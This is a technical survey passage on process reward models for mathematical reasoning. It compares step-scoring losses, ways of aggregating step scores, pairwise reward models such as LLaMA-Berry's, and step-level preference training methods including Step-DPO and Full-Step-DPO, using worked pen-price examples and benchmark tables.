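The formula does not rank the wrong steps against each other. Li and Li trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which follow the first-error convention, so any ranking of the steps after a mistake would be partly artificial. A version of the loss that ranked the wrong steps usually gave worse results.

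Li and Li also tested the theory with a real model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, instead of the ideal problem-solver. They sampled 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones. Trace errors are exceptions to the ordering. B's first step, for example, is wrong but leaves the chance of success high.

One example compares how two models score a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 that has a sign error in its fourth step. The score of a PRM trained with cross-entropy falls from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step and then declines slowly. The ranking model's score, converted back to a probability, falls from 0.48 to 0.004, which makes the error much easier to see. But the ranking model gives the three correct steps before the error Q-values slightly below 0, when in theory they should be above 0, so its scores are better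 read as a ranking than as accurate probabilities.

The headline result is also the most favourable comparison available. In best-of-128 on MATH-500, with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the ranking loss reached 51.4 percent accuracy and cross-entropy reached 39.8. With eight solutions, the same two models scored 47.6 and 43.6 percent. The best margin varied with the language model that wrote the solutions. With the margin ζ fixed at 4 and 128 solutions, the gain was 8 points for Llama and between 2 and 3 points for two weaker models. Margins of 0 and 16 were generally worse than those in between, so users have to tune the margin.

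### Writing a critique before the grade

The PRMs described so far output a score immediately after reading a step. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is too hard when the mathematics is difficult, and has the model write an analysis first. For each step, the model reviews the earlier steps, examines the current step's purpose and the source of its data, checks that it is consistent with the earlier steps, and verifies the calculation. It then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct.

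Training has two stages:

1. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes four analyses of each step taken from PRM800K. The researchers keep only those whose verdict matches the human grade, which leaves about 289,000. A 7-billion-parameter model then learns to reproduce them word by word, and the loss is the sum of −log p over every token of the analysis and the verdict.
2. The smaller model writes several analyses of the same step. Those that reach the right verdict become the preferred texts in DPO, and those that reach the wrong one become the rejected texts. Here the preference pairs consist of critiques, whereas most preference training for reward models compares solutions.

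A step's final score is the average probability of "Yes" over several independently written analyses. If three analyses give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the step scores 0.7.

A problem about emirps, which are primes that give another prime when their digits are reversed, shows what this can add. The task is to find the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The solution notes that 19 is prime but forgets to reverse it, then moves on to 23 and correctly observes that 32 is not prime. A PRM that scores directly gave this last step 0.86, since its arithmetic is right. R-PRM's analysis went back to the missing check of 19, and the step scored about 0.05. (The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13.)

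She and colleagues tested their model on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, and is high only if both are high. The results for several 7-billion-parameter PRMs were:

| Model | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Direct scores, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
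| R-PRM after stage 1, ten analyses per step | 65.2 |
| R-PRM after stage 2, one analysis per step | 61.3 |
| R-PRM after stage 2, ten analyses per step | 70.4 |
| Direct scores, trained on Zhang and colleagues' filtered data | 73.5 |

Much of the gain comes from averaging several analyses, because a single analysis improves on direct scoring by only about 5 points. Some also comes from the cut-off, as both methods count a step as wrong when its score is below 0.5. This works well for R-PRM but makes the direct scorer miss many errors. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, R-PRM leads the direct scorer by 13 points with this cut-off, but by only about 6 when each model uses its own best cut-off. The last row of the table shows that a direct scorer can match R-PRM with enough good labels. Critiques seem most useful when labels are scarce. R-PRM trained on about 64,000 examples did better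 than the direct scorer trained on about 265,000.

The analyses also take time. On one H100 processor, a later version of R-PRM needed 0.18 seconds to grade a solution with one analysis per step and 1.08 seconds with ten. Shuaijie She and colleagues recommend four, which took 0.52 seconds and gave most of the benefit.

R-PRM writes a separate analysis of each step, whereas newer models examine the solution as a whole. The model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* writes one chain of reasoning about the complete solution before grading any step. It learns only from whether its verdict on the answer was right, without the human grades that R-PRM needs to decide which critiques are good. This training may not teach it to catch the mistake in pen solution B, because a model can miss the bad subtraction and still judge correctly that the price is right.

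*GPRM* (2026) also avoids scoring each step independently and instead evaluates the solution recursively from beginning to end. In its comparison table, GenPRM, another 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before grading, scores 74.3 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that was not trained as a PRM, scores 87.9. A capable general model can therefore grade steps better than a small specialist, though usually at a higher cost per solution.

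### Combining the step scores

Best-of-N needs one number per solution. The four most common rules take the product of the step scores, the lowest score, the average, or the score of the last step. They can disagree even on very short solutions, as these invented correctness scores show:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no errors) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
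| B (wrong first step, right answer) | 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| C (wrong last step) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The last-step rule gives A and B the same score here because B's final addition is correct on its own. A PRM whose training labels stop at the first error has not been trained on the steps that follow one, so its scores may rise again after a mistake, as they do in B. If the training labels mark every step after an error as wrong, B's last step should score low too.

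Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step probabilities because it is the model's probability that every step is correct. The steps need not be independent, because each p_t is the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are, as in the calculation for the first error.

They also had to decide what to do with the neutral grade. If their PRM gives a step a 0.70 probability of being positive, 0.25 of being neutral and 0.05 of being negative, the step scores 0.95 when neutral counts as good and 0.70 when it counts as bad. They tested both choices with the product and with the minimum, selecting the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems:

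| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

"Let's Verify Step by Step" adopted the best-scoring of four combinations, which multiplies the step probabilities and counts neutral steps as positive, but described the differences as minor. The largest gap, 0.8 points, is four problems out of 500, which is too few to show that any of the four combinations is better.

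### How the product penalises length

Every score below 1 makes the product smaller, so a long solution loses more than a short one of the same quality. If every step scores p, a solution with n steps scores p to the power n:

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30 steps at 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

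The ten-step solution with 0.95 per step scores higher overall than the thirty-step solution with 0.98 per step, even though each step in the shorter solution scores lower. To match ten steps at 0.98, a thirty-step solution needs an average of about 0.993 per step.

Some penalty for length is reasonable if the scores are accurate probabilities, because thirty steps offer more opportunities for error than ten. But a PRM may give 0.98 to steps that are certainly correct because its scores rarely go higher, and the penalty then has nothing to do with the risk of a mistake. The penalty also depends on layout, since splitting one calculation over two lines adds another factor to the product. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

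Taking the minimum step score removes the penalty for length when all steps have the same score. In practice, scores vary between steps, and a longer solution is more likely to include an unusually low one, so the minimum reduces the bias against longer solutions but doesn't eliminate it.

Averaging removes the effect of length but weakens the effect of a mistake. A solution with 29 steps at 0.98 and one obvious error at 0.05 averages 0.95, higher than a correct solution whose steps all score 0.94. The product is 0.03 and the minimum is 0.05, so either of those rules would reject the flawed solution. However, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average selected slightly better solutions than the minimum. The paper still used the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. It also tested the maximum, which did badly, as one would expect when a single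 good step can hide any number of bad ones.

The geometric mean takes the nth root of the product of the n step scores. This cancels the effect of length when scores are equal, but the result still falls sharply if one score is close to 0. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested it on problems that combine images and text, against four other rules, including the share of steps judged correct and a rule that rewards unbroken runs of correct steps. The geometric mean was the best or close to the best throughout when used to choose among eight solutions.

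### Matching the rule to the meaning of the scores

These rules assume that a low score indicates a bad step, which is not always true of a success score. Suppose a model solves a hard problem without mistakes, and its chance of success after each of four steps is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The product is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.2, because the early scores are low when most of the work still lies ahead. The last score, 1, already reflects the whole solution.

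For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend the last-step score for PRMs trained on rollout labels. In their best-of-N tests, the last-step score did much better than the product or the minimum for these PRMs. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on grades from people or a judge model.

Later papers do not follow this advice consistently. Jia and colleagues use the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, including one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. They use the minimum for models with unrestricted scores, such as Li and Li's, where the product would make no sense because two negative Q-values multiply to a positive number. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last-step score for all the PRMs it compares. The choice does not always matter. The PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* estimates correctness,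 so the product should suit it better than the last-step score, but their average accuracies differed by at most 1 point across four language models.

However, the choice of scoring rule could affect comparisons between training methods. Li and Li took the minimum step score for every PRM they tested, including the cross-entropy model trained on rollout labels. If the last-step score would have suited that model better, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, some of the ranking loss's advantage comes from the scoring rule.

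### When the lowest score is on the final answer

Zhang and colleagues also checked which step gets the lowest score, since that score is the minimum and largely determines the product. They used eight solutions per problem, all from one language model. Four openly available PRMs gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 percent of the solutions. Zhang and colleagues' own two PRMs did so much less often.

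They conclude that the four models have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome and behave more like ORMs. They attribute this to the practice of developing PRMs to do well at best-of-N, which checks only whether the selected answer is right.

The training labels could also explain this pattern. At least three of the four PRMs learned from final answers, either through rollouts or the method of Yuan and colleagues. In Li and Li's ordering, the chance of success keeps falling after a mistake, so the lowest score in a failed solution should be at the end. A good success estimator would show this pattern on wrong solutions even without being tuned for best-of-N. The pattern would be more worrying in solutions with a right answer, where the chance of success should be highest at the end, but the 40 percent figure covers right and wrong answers together.

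A separate test gives clearer evidence that these models give too little weight to the reasoning steps. On ProcessBench solutions with errors in the reasoning trace, the four PRMs located the erroneous step 14 to 28 percent of the time, averaged over four problem sets. A PRM of similar size trained on PRM800K's human grades located it 38 percent of the time.

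## How are step grades turned into comparisons of whole solutions?

A preference pair only requires knowing which of two solutions to the same problem is better, so the solutions don't need individual scores. Researchers have derived these comparisons from step grades in several ways, some of which keep much more of the information in the grades than others.

### The pairs in four solutions

Four solutions make six possible pairs. For the pen solutions, suppose that the step grades favour whichever solution gets further before its first mistake:

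| Pair | Final answers favour | Step grades favour |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Neither (both right) | A |
| A and C | A | A |
| A and D | A | A |
| B and C | B | C |
| B and D | B | Neither (both wrong from step 1) |
| C and D | Neither (both wrong) | C |

Final answers decide four of the pairs and step grades decide five. They agree on two and conflict on B and C. Step grades also decide two pairs that final answers leave tied, preferring A to B and C to D. The first preference rewards sound working behind a right answer, and the second rewards a solution that was nearly right. *TPO* (2024) argues for using pairs like C and D because one wrong solution may contain more correct steps than another, and a method that only compares right answers with wrong ones ignores that difference.

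### Building solutions out of graded steps

The largest conversion of this kind comes from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Berry*, a system for solving competition mathematics. Its reward model compares two solutions at a time. The researchers built the training data from PRM800K's human step grades and from OpenMathInstruct-1, a set of solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with labels for whether the answer is right. The construction has five stages:

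1. For a PRM800K problem, sample steps with various grades and join them into a complete solution.
2. Pair two of these solutions and compare the grades of their last steps. If the grades differ, prefer the solution whose last step has the better grade.
3. If the last steps have the same grade, prefer the solution made of higher-graded steps.
4. For an OpenMathInstruct-1 problem, pair a solution that has the right answer with one that does not, and prefer the right one. Leave out any solution that runs Python code.
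5. Remove material that may overlap with the test problems of GSM8K and MATH.

This produced 7,780,951 training entries. Prioritizing the last step also resolves many conflicting pairs, since that step usually contains the answer.

In the pen problem, A ranks above C at stage 2 because A's last step is right and C's is wrong. Stage 3 would compare A with a version of A that opens with "We need the total price" in place of a useful calculation. Both end correctly, but the second has a neutral step where A has a positive one. The rule is less clear for solutions of different lengths, and the appendix that describes the construction gives no formula. Three positive steps might rank above or below four positive steps and one neutral one, depending on whether one averages the grades or counts the positive ones.

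The entries far outnumber the human judgments behind them. Suppose a problem has five steps, with three graded alternatives for each. Those 15 grades allow 3⁵ = 243 solutions, which make 29,403 pairs. All the pairs rely on the same 15 grades, so a single labelling mistake can affect thousands of entries. *LLaMA-Berry* does not report how many of the 7.78 million entries came from each dataset.

### Whether the joined steps make sense

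A labeller graded each PRM800K step in the context of the steps before it. Joining steps from different places can break that context, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues report no check that the joined solutions are coherent.

PRM800K's labellers never graded a step that continued from a negative one. If a joined solution has graded steps after a negative step, there must be a break between them, because the later steps originally followed something else.

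Here is what such a solution could look like for the pens:

| Step | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 groups | D | Negative |
| 4 × 2 = 8 | A | Positive |
| 8 + 1 = 9 | A | Positive |

The second line uses a 4 that appears nowhere in the first. A reward model could learn to prefer A to this solution by detecting either the wrong multiplication or the missing 4. Detecting the missing 4 would help little with the real solution D, in which the model carries the 36 forward and reaches 73 with no such mismatch between lines.

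Not every join causes this problem. Exchanging one correct step for another may do no harm, since the alternatives in PRM800K's first phase were often near-repeats. A solution that ends at its negative step can also be coherent. Learning to notice breaks has some value, because language models sometimes reach a right answer by an unexplained jump. Joining steps also creates solutions of type B, with a wrong step and a right ending, which PRM800K otherwise lacks. But these examples are artificial, and a model trained on them may not recognise the mistakes that language models actually make. The paper does not test the reward model on pairs of intact solutions with human step grades, which would show how much the joins matter.

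### One question for every pair

*LLaMA-Berry* presents each pair to the reward model as a question: "For Question Q, is solution a1 better than solution a2?" The correct answer is "Yes" if a1 is preferred and "No" otherwise. The reward model is a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and *LLaMA-Berry* uses the model's probability of "Yes" as the probability that a1 is better.

The researchers trained the model with DPO. The question includes both solutions, and the preferred and rejected texts are the words "Yes" and "No". With such short responses, DPO comes close to ordinary classification. If the starting model is evenly split between the two words and β is 1, the DPO loss equals −log p, where p is the trained model's probability for the correct word. Many PRMs use this same cross-entropy loss for a single step.

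Zhang, Wu and colleagues give two reasons for comparing solutions instead of scoring each separately. First, standards vary between problems, so a score of 0.8 may mean different things for an easy sum and an olympiad proof. Second, a model that reads both solutions can detect differences too subtle to show in separate scores.

A drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of solutions. An ordinary reward model needs only 16 scores for 16 solutions, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. The results can also contradict one another. The paper writes the preference probability in the Bradley-Terry form, which gives every solution its own score, so if A is preferred to B and B to C, A must be preferred to C. But the model's probabilities come from separate comparisons, and nothing in the training forces them to be consistent.

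### From verdicts to a ranking

The system turns the pairwise verdicts into a ranking with a version of the Borda count, a voting method. Suppose the model gives these verdicts on the pen solutions, where 1 means that the solution in the row beats the one in the column:

| | A | B | C | D | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
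| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The solutions rank A, C, B, D by number of wins. A formula then spreads them evenly between 1 and 0:

score = 1 − (rank − 1) / (number of solutions − 1)

A gets 1, C gets 0.67, B gets 0.33 and D gets 0. These scores show only how the four solutions rank, so A would still get 1 if all four were wrong.

Before counting wins, the method fills in verdicts that follow from others. If A beats C and C beats D, it records that A beats D. This step, called transitive closure, helps when the model is undecided about a pair. The method then compares solutions with equal numbers of wins further, using the model's probabilities from both orders of the question.

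The closure works badly when the verdicts form a circle. Suppose the model makes one mistake in the table above and prefers D to A. A still beats C, C beats D, and now D beats A. Every solution then beats every other through some chain of wins, so all four tie with three wins. The tie-break does not solve this, because it relies on the same circular verdicts. A Borda count without the closure would give A and C two wins each and B and D one each, which still separates the better pair from the worse. The pseudocode printed in the paper gives another result because it overwrites verdicts as it goes. If it takes these solutions in alphabetical order, it ranks D first.

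*LLaMA-Berry* includes a proof that the ranking approaches the true one as independent verdicts on each pair accumulate. Let m be the margin by which the chance of a correct verdict exceeds one half, n the number of solutions, and δ the acceptable probability of any wrong verdict. The number of verdicts required for each pair is

T ≥ ln(n(n − 1) / δ) / (2m²)

For 16 solutions, a 60 percent chance of a correct verdict and δ = 0.05, this comes to 424 verdicts per pair. The proof is a poor fit for the actual system, which reads a single probability from the model for each question. Asking the model again would not help if it consistently misjudges a certain kind of mistake.

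### What LLaMA-Berry achieved

In the full system, the ranking guides a search. Llama 3.1 8B, with no additional training, writes a solution, criticises it and rewrites it. Each complete solution becomes a point in a tree, and the system repeatedly chooses one to improve, balancing solutions that rank highly against those it has rarely tried. A solution's value is 90 percent its score in the overall ranking and 10 percent its record against its neighbours in the tree.

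The table compares this search with the same model's single answers and with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer from eight attempts:

| Test | Single answer | Majority of 8 | Search, 8 rounds | Search, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.6% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| MATH | 47.2% | 54.8% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 24.8% | 47.2% | 55.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
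| GPQA Diamond | 30.4% | 39.4% | 77.3% | 92.4% |

The AIME set has 30 competition problems, so its last figure means 8 solved instead of 2. GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, each with four possible answers.

The GPQA result makes it unclear what the search columns measure. The paper describes them as the accuracy of the solution that the reward model ranks highest. If so, a model that scores close to chance on single answers reached 92.4 percent, well above the 78.0 percent that the same paper lists for OpenAI's much stronger o1. If a question instead counted as solved whenever any of the 16 solutions was right, the figure would be unremarkable, since 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99 percent of the time. The paper also reports a "solved rate", defined as the percentage of problems that have solutions meeting the criteria. This definition fits either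 interpretation, and the solved rates for GSM8K and AIME are almost identical to the values in the table.

Majority voting avoids this uncertainty because it does not depend on the reward model's final choice. With the older Llama 3 8B, a majority vote over 16 rounds of search scored 39.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 33.8 percent for a vote over 128 independent attempts. On GSM8K, the figures were 88.1 and 84.7 percent. The search produced better sets of solutions, although some of the improvement may come from the rewriting.

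The researchers also removed parts of the system and measured the solved rate again:

| Version | GSM8K, 8 rounds | GSM8K, 16 rounds | AIME 2024, 8 rounds | AIME 2024, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting, no search tree | 78.9% | 78.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Search, with the model rating its own solutions | 82.0% | 81.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Search with the pairwise reward model | 95.0% | 96.1% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

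The pairwise reward model appears to make a large difference, but the second version also lacks the Borda ranking, so the comparison does not separate their contributions. The researchers also did not train a version on the OpenMathInstruct-1 pairs alone, so their results do not show whether the human step grades improved the reward model or whether pairs of right and wrong solutions would have worked just as well.

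### Using PRM800K without its step grades

A much simpler conversion ignores the step grades and ranks solutions only by whether their final answers are right. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* to turn the second phase of PRM800K into one of the 14 preference datasets they compared. For each problem that had at least one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, they picked one of each at random, which gave 6,949 pairs of whole solutions.

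The method does not use the human step grades to form these pairs. For the pen solutions, it would pick one of four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C or B over D. B is the preferred solution in two of these, although a labeller would have rejected its first step.

The researchers used DPO to train Tülu 2, a general assistant with 13 billion parameters, on each dataset in turn. The PRM800K pairs raised its reasoning score, an average over GSM8K and other reasoning tasks, from 47.8 to 49.7. This was the fourth-highest reasoning score among the 14 datasets, though the PRM800K set was the smallest. The overall average rose only from 56.8 to 56.9, because small losses in truthfulness and instruction-following offset the gains in reasoning and coding. UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 general comparisons labelled by a language model, raised the reasoning score to 50.9 and the overall average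 to 61.0.

Ivison and colleagues also trained reward models on a mixture of six datasets that included the PRM800K pairs. When these reward models chose the best of 16 answers to GSM8K problems, the mixture made little difference. The 13-billion-parameter reward model reached 60.5 percent with either the mixture or UltraFeedback alone, and the 70-billion-parameter one reached 67.5 percent with the mixture and 67.0 percent with UltraFeedback alone. The PRM800K pairs made up less than 3 percent of the mixture, too little for a fair test of their value. Neither experiment tests the value of step grades, but the first shows that a few thousand pairs of one right and one wrong solution can improve reasoning slightly, and any method that uses the grades should do better than that.

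### Pairing solutions that have the same answer

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, used step rewards to compare pairs of solutions that were tied on their final answers. The step rewards came from rollouts rather than human grades. They worked mainly on logic puzzles with multiple-choice answers.

The researchers trained a PRM to predict how many continuations from a step reach the right answer. A step's reward is the predicted probability that at least a set number of continuations succeed. Suppose there are three continuations and at least two must succeed. If the PRM gives a probability of 0.3 to exactly two successes and 0.5 to three, the step's reward is 0.8.

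The reward of a whole solution is the product of its step rewards. The researchers paired solutions that had the right answer but whose rewards differed by more than a fixed margin, with the higher-reward solution marked as preferred. They added these pairs to ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions and trained the language model on both kinds with DPO.

This would separate pen solution A from B only if the margin is small enough. B's subtraction is wrong, but most continuations from it reach the right price. The PRM might give A's steps 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and B's steps 0.85, 0.97 and 0.99. The products are 0.91 and 0.82, so the two solutions form a pair with a margin of 0.05 but not with a margin of 0.2. The method works best on mistakes that make the right answer less likely, even if the solution happened to reach it.

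The additional pairs helped with logic. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on LogiQA-v2, one of the two sets of puzzles:

| Training | LogiQA-v2 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| DPO on right-against-wrong pairs | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| DPO with the step-reward pairs added | 55.5% | 61.7% |

Most of the improvement came from pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the step rewards added between 1 and 2.5 points. The effect was less consistent in mathematics. For a small Gemma model, the added pairs raised accuracy on GSM8K from 50.6 to 52.8 percent but lowered it on MATH from 16.0 to 15.7 percent. For a stronger mathematical model, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on GSM8K and rose by 0.5 points on MATH. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the small model was too weak on MATH to produce reliable rollouts.

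Preference pairs in which both solutions are correct are meant to improve the working, so accuracy is not the best measure of their effect. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 to compare the two trained models' explanations on 261 puzzles that both had solved. GPT-4 preferred the explanation from the model trained with step rewards in 67.8 percent of cases overall, and found its working more reasonable in 52.5 percent and more concise in nearly 60 percent. Part of the overall preference may reflect brevity, since multiplying step rewards favours shorter solutions.

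### What a pair leaves out

Step grades show where a solution first goes wrong, but a comparison of two whole solutions shows only which one is better. Under the first-error convention, a three-step solution has four possible results: a first mistake at step 1, 2 or 3, or no mistake. Two such solutions have 16 possible combinations of results, but the comparison has only two possible outcomes, since ties usually drop out of the data. Two ten-step solutions have 121 combinations, and comparing them still gives one of two outcomes.

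The label "A is better than C" therefore omits that C's first two steps were right and its last addition was wrong. A reward model trained on such pairs has to infer where the errors are from many examples, as an ORM does. Grading the steps still helps, because it ranks pairs such as A and B that final answers cannot, but the comparisons lose most of the detail in the grades.

The pair also omits how much better the preferred solution is. C has one addition error and D uses a completely wrong method, yet the standard loss counts A over C and A over D equally. *CPL* (2024) adds an estimate of each step's advantage to the DPO loss, so that the size of the difference affects training.

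Comparisons also omit a third fact, which is whether either solution is good. "C is better than D" is a useful comparison, but both solutions give the wrong price. A reward model trained only on comparisons can correctly rank C above D without indicating that a user should reject both.

### Comparing next steps instead

One way to keep the location of an error is to compare single steps that follow the same beginning. *Step-DPO*, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a solution up to its first mistake. The rejected text is the mistaken step, and the preferred text is a correct step that could have come next. For pen solution C, the training example would be:

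| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Shared beginning | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups; 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Preferred next step | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Rejected next step | 8 + 1 = 10 |

The loss is the usual DPO loss, calculated only on the next step. This is meant to avoid penalising the correct steps before the mistake, because ordinary DPO lowers the probability of a rejected solution as a whole, possibly including its correct steps.

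The pair A and C is an exception. Their first two lines are identical, so the probabilities of those lines cancel when DPO subtracts one solution's score from the other's, and the loss is the same as in *Step-DPO*. But two independently written solutions rarely begin with the same words. If C had started with "Twelve pens make four sets of three", ordinary DPO would have lowered the probability of that correct line along with that of the wrong addition.

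The original method used GPT-4 to find the mistakes. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) rebuilt it as a baseline with automatic grades from a Math-Shepherd reward model, pairing solutions that diverge at a particular step. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another method, Step-Controlled DPO, which deliberately generates errors at chosen steps, so their locations are known from the start. The survey also describes a general shift in preference training from whole solutions towards single steps.

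### Weighting every step

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that *Step-DPO* learns from one step and ignores the rest of the solution. They keep whole solutions as pairs but give each step its own weight in the training update. In the preferred solution, steps with higher rewards get more weight. In the rejected solution, steps with lower rewards get more. If r_i is the reward of step i, the weights are

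preferred solution: exp(γ r_i) / sum over all its steps j of exp(γ r_j)

rejected solution: exp(−γ r_i) / sum over all its steps j of exp(−γ r_j)

The constant γ (gamma) controls how far the weights depend on the rewards. Suppose C is the rejected solution, with step rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40:

| Step of solution C | Reward | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Weight at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 groups | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.004 |
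| 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| 8 + 1 = 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.989 |

The researchers used γ = 0.5, which makes the weighting mild. The two correct steps together still receive more weight than the mistake. Since the rewards lie between 0 and 1, no step can receive more than about 1.65 times the weight of another. A very high γ would put almost all the weight on one step, much as *Step-DPO* does. Accuracy fell when γ was too high or too low.

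Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step of a solution with the result of its final answer, rather than grading each step individually. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM the same way, and it makes the reward an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues then averaged the step rewards in each solution and selected the four correct solutions with the highest averages and the four wrong ones with the lowest. Pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gave 16 comparisons.

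They compared the three methods on four language models. The results on MATH were:

| Language model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

*Full-Step-DPO* performed best for all four models, but its lead over *Step-DPO* ranged from 3.2 points for Llama to 0.3 for DeepSeekMath. The comparison with ordinary DPO is hard to interpret because Qwen2 lost 33.9 points on MATH and 61 on GSM8K after DPO, which suggests that training broke down. Whole-solution pairs do not always have this effect; Jiao and colleagues used them to improve their models. The advantage over ordinary DPO may also come partly from the scale of the updates. *Full-Step-DPO* averages over steps because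 the weights in each solution add up to 1, whereas ordinary DPO sums over steps and makes larger changes for longer solutions. Testing a version with equal weights for all steps would separate that effect from the effect of the rewards.

### Step pairs for a model that searches

*PRO-Step* compares possible next steps for a language model that searches for documents to answer a question. At each point, the model generates several possible next steps, which might be a line of reasoning, a search or an answer. A separate grader judges whether each step is sound and whether the documents support it. A step's value combines that grade with the quality of the answers that follow from it. Two steps from the same point become a pair if their values differ enough. This produced 15,877 pairs from 5,000 questions.

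The researchers kept and graded every step after a mistake instead of using the first-error convention. A poor search need not ruin the steps after it, because the model can try again with better terms.

The trained model gave exactly the expected answer to 34.5 percent of questions, averaged over five test sets. When the researchers built the pairs from answer quality alone, the figure was 32.7 percent. Unlike the *LLaMA-Berry* experiments, this comparison isolates the contribution of step grades, which is modest.

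*PRO-Step* also tested whether pairing is necessary. Training the model only to imitate the preferred steps gave 30.2 percent, and training it on separate steps marked good or bad gave 28.0 percent. Pairs did better than both, perhaps because two possible next steps from the same point show the model exactly which choice to change. The comparison with separately marked steps is not quite even, because their labels came from the grader alone, while the pairs also used the quality of the final answers.

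## Which solution is preferred when step grades and final answers disagree?

Pen solution B reaches the right price despite a senseless first step, while C goes wrong only in its last addition. Judging by final answers favours B, and judging by step grades favours C. Researchers who use both labels need a rule for deciding which solution to prefer.

Under the first-error convention, a pair conflicts only if two things are true. The solution with the right answer must contain a wrong step, because a flawless solution cannot lose on step grades. The solution with the wrong answer must also get further before its first mistake. Of the six pen pairs, only B and C meet both conditions. Three simple rules decide the pairs as follows:

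| Pair | The two labels | Answer first, steps break ties | Steps first, answers break ties | Drop conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Answers tie | A | A | A |
| A and C | Agree | A | A | A |
| A and D | Agree | A | A | A |
| B and C | Conflict | B | C | – |
| B and D | Steps tie | B | B | B |
| C and D | Answers tie | C | C | C |
| Order | | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D | A first, D last |

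Dropping the conflicting pair, B and C, from the training data does not stop the reward model from ranking them, because it gives every solution a score. The five remaining pairs do not determine their order, since B and C both rank below A and above D. The order will depend on what the model learns from other problems. Many pairs that differ only in their working, like A and B, would train it to score wrong steps low and so rank C higher, while many pairs that differ only in their answers, like B and D, would lead it to rank B higher.

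### Putting the answer first

The argument for favouring the final answer is that its grade is usually more reliable than the step grades. A program can compare an answer with an answer key almost without error, whereas people, rollouts and judge models all misgrade some steps. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. One of their examples is computer chip layout. Developers can optimise a layout directly for power consumption and area, but grading each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

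Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, built this order into a reward. They trained reward models that read two responses, write a critique and then name the better response. The critique corresponds to the working and the verdict to the final answer. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is

reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong

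reward = 1 + λ × (critique grade) if the verdict is right

The critique grade is 1 if its main points are similar enough to those in a human critique, and 0 otherwise. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Under the same rule, pen solution A would get 1 + λ, B would get 1, and C and D would get 0. A would score higher than B because its working is better, but C would get no credit for being nearly right.

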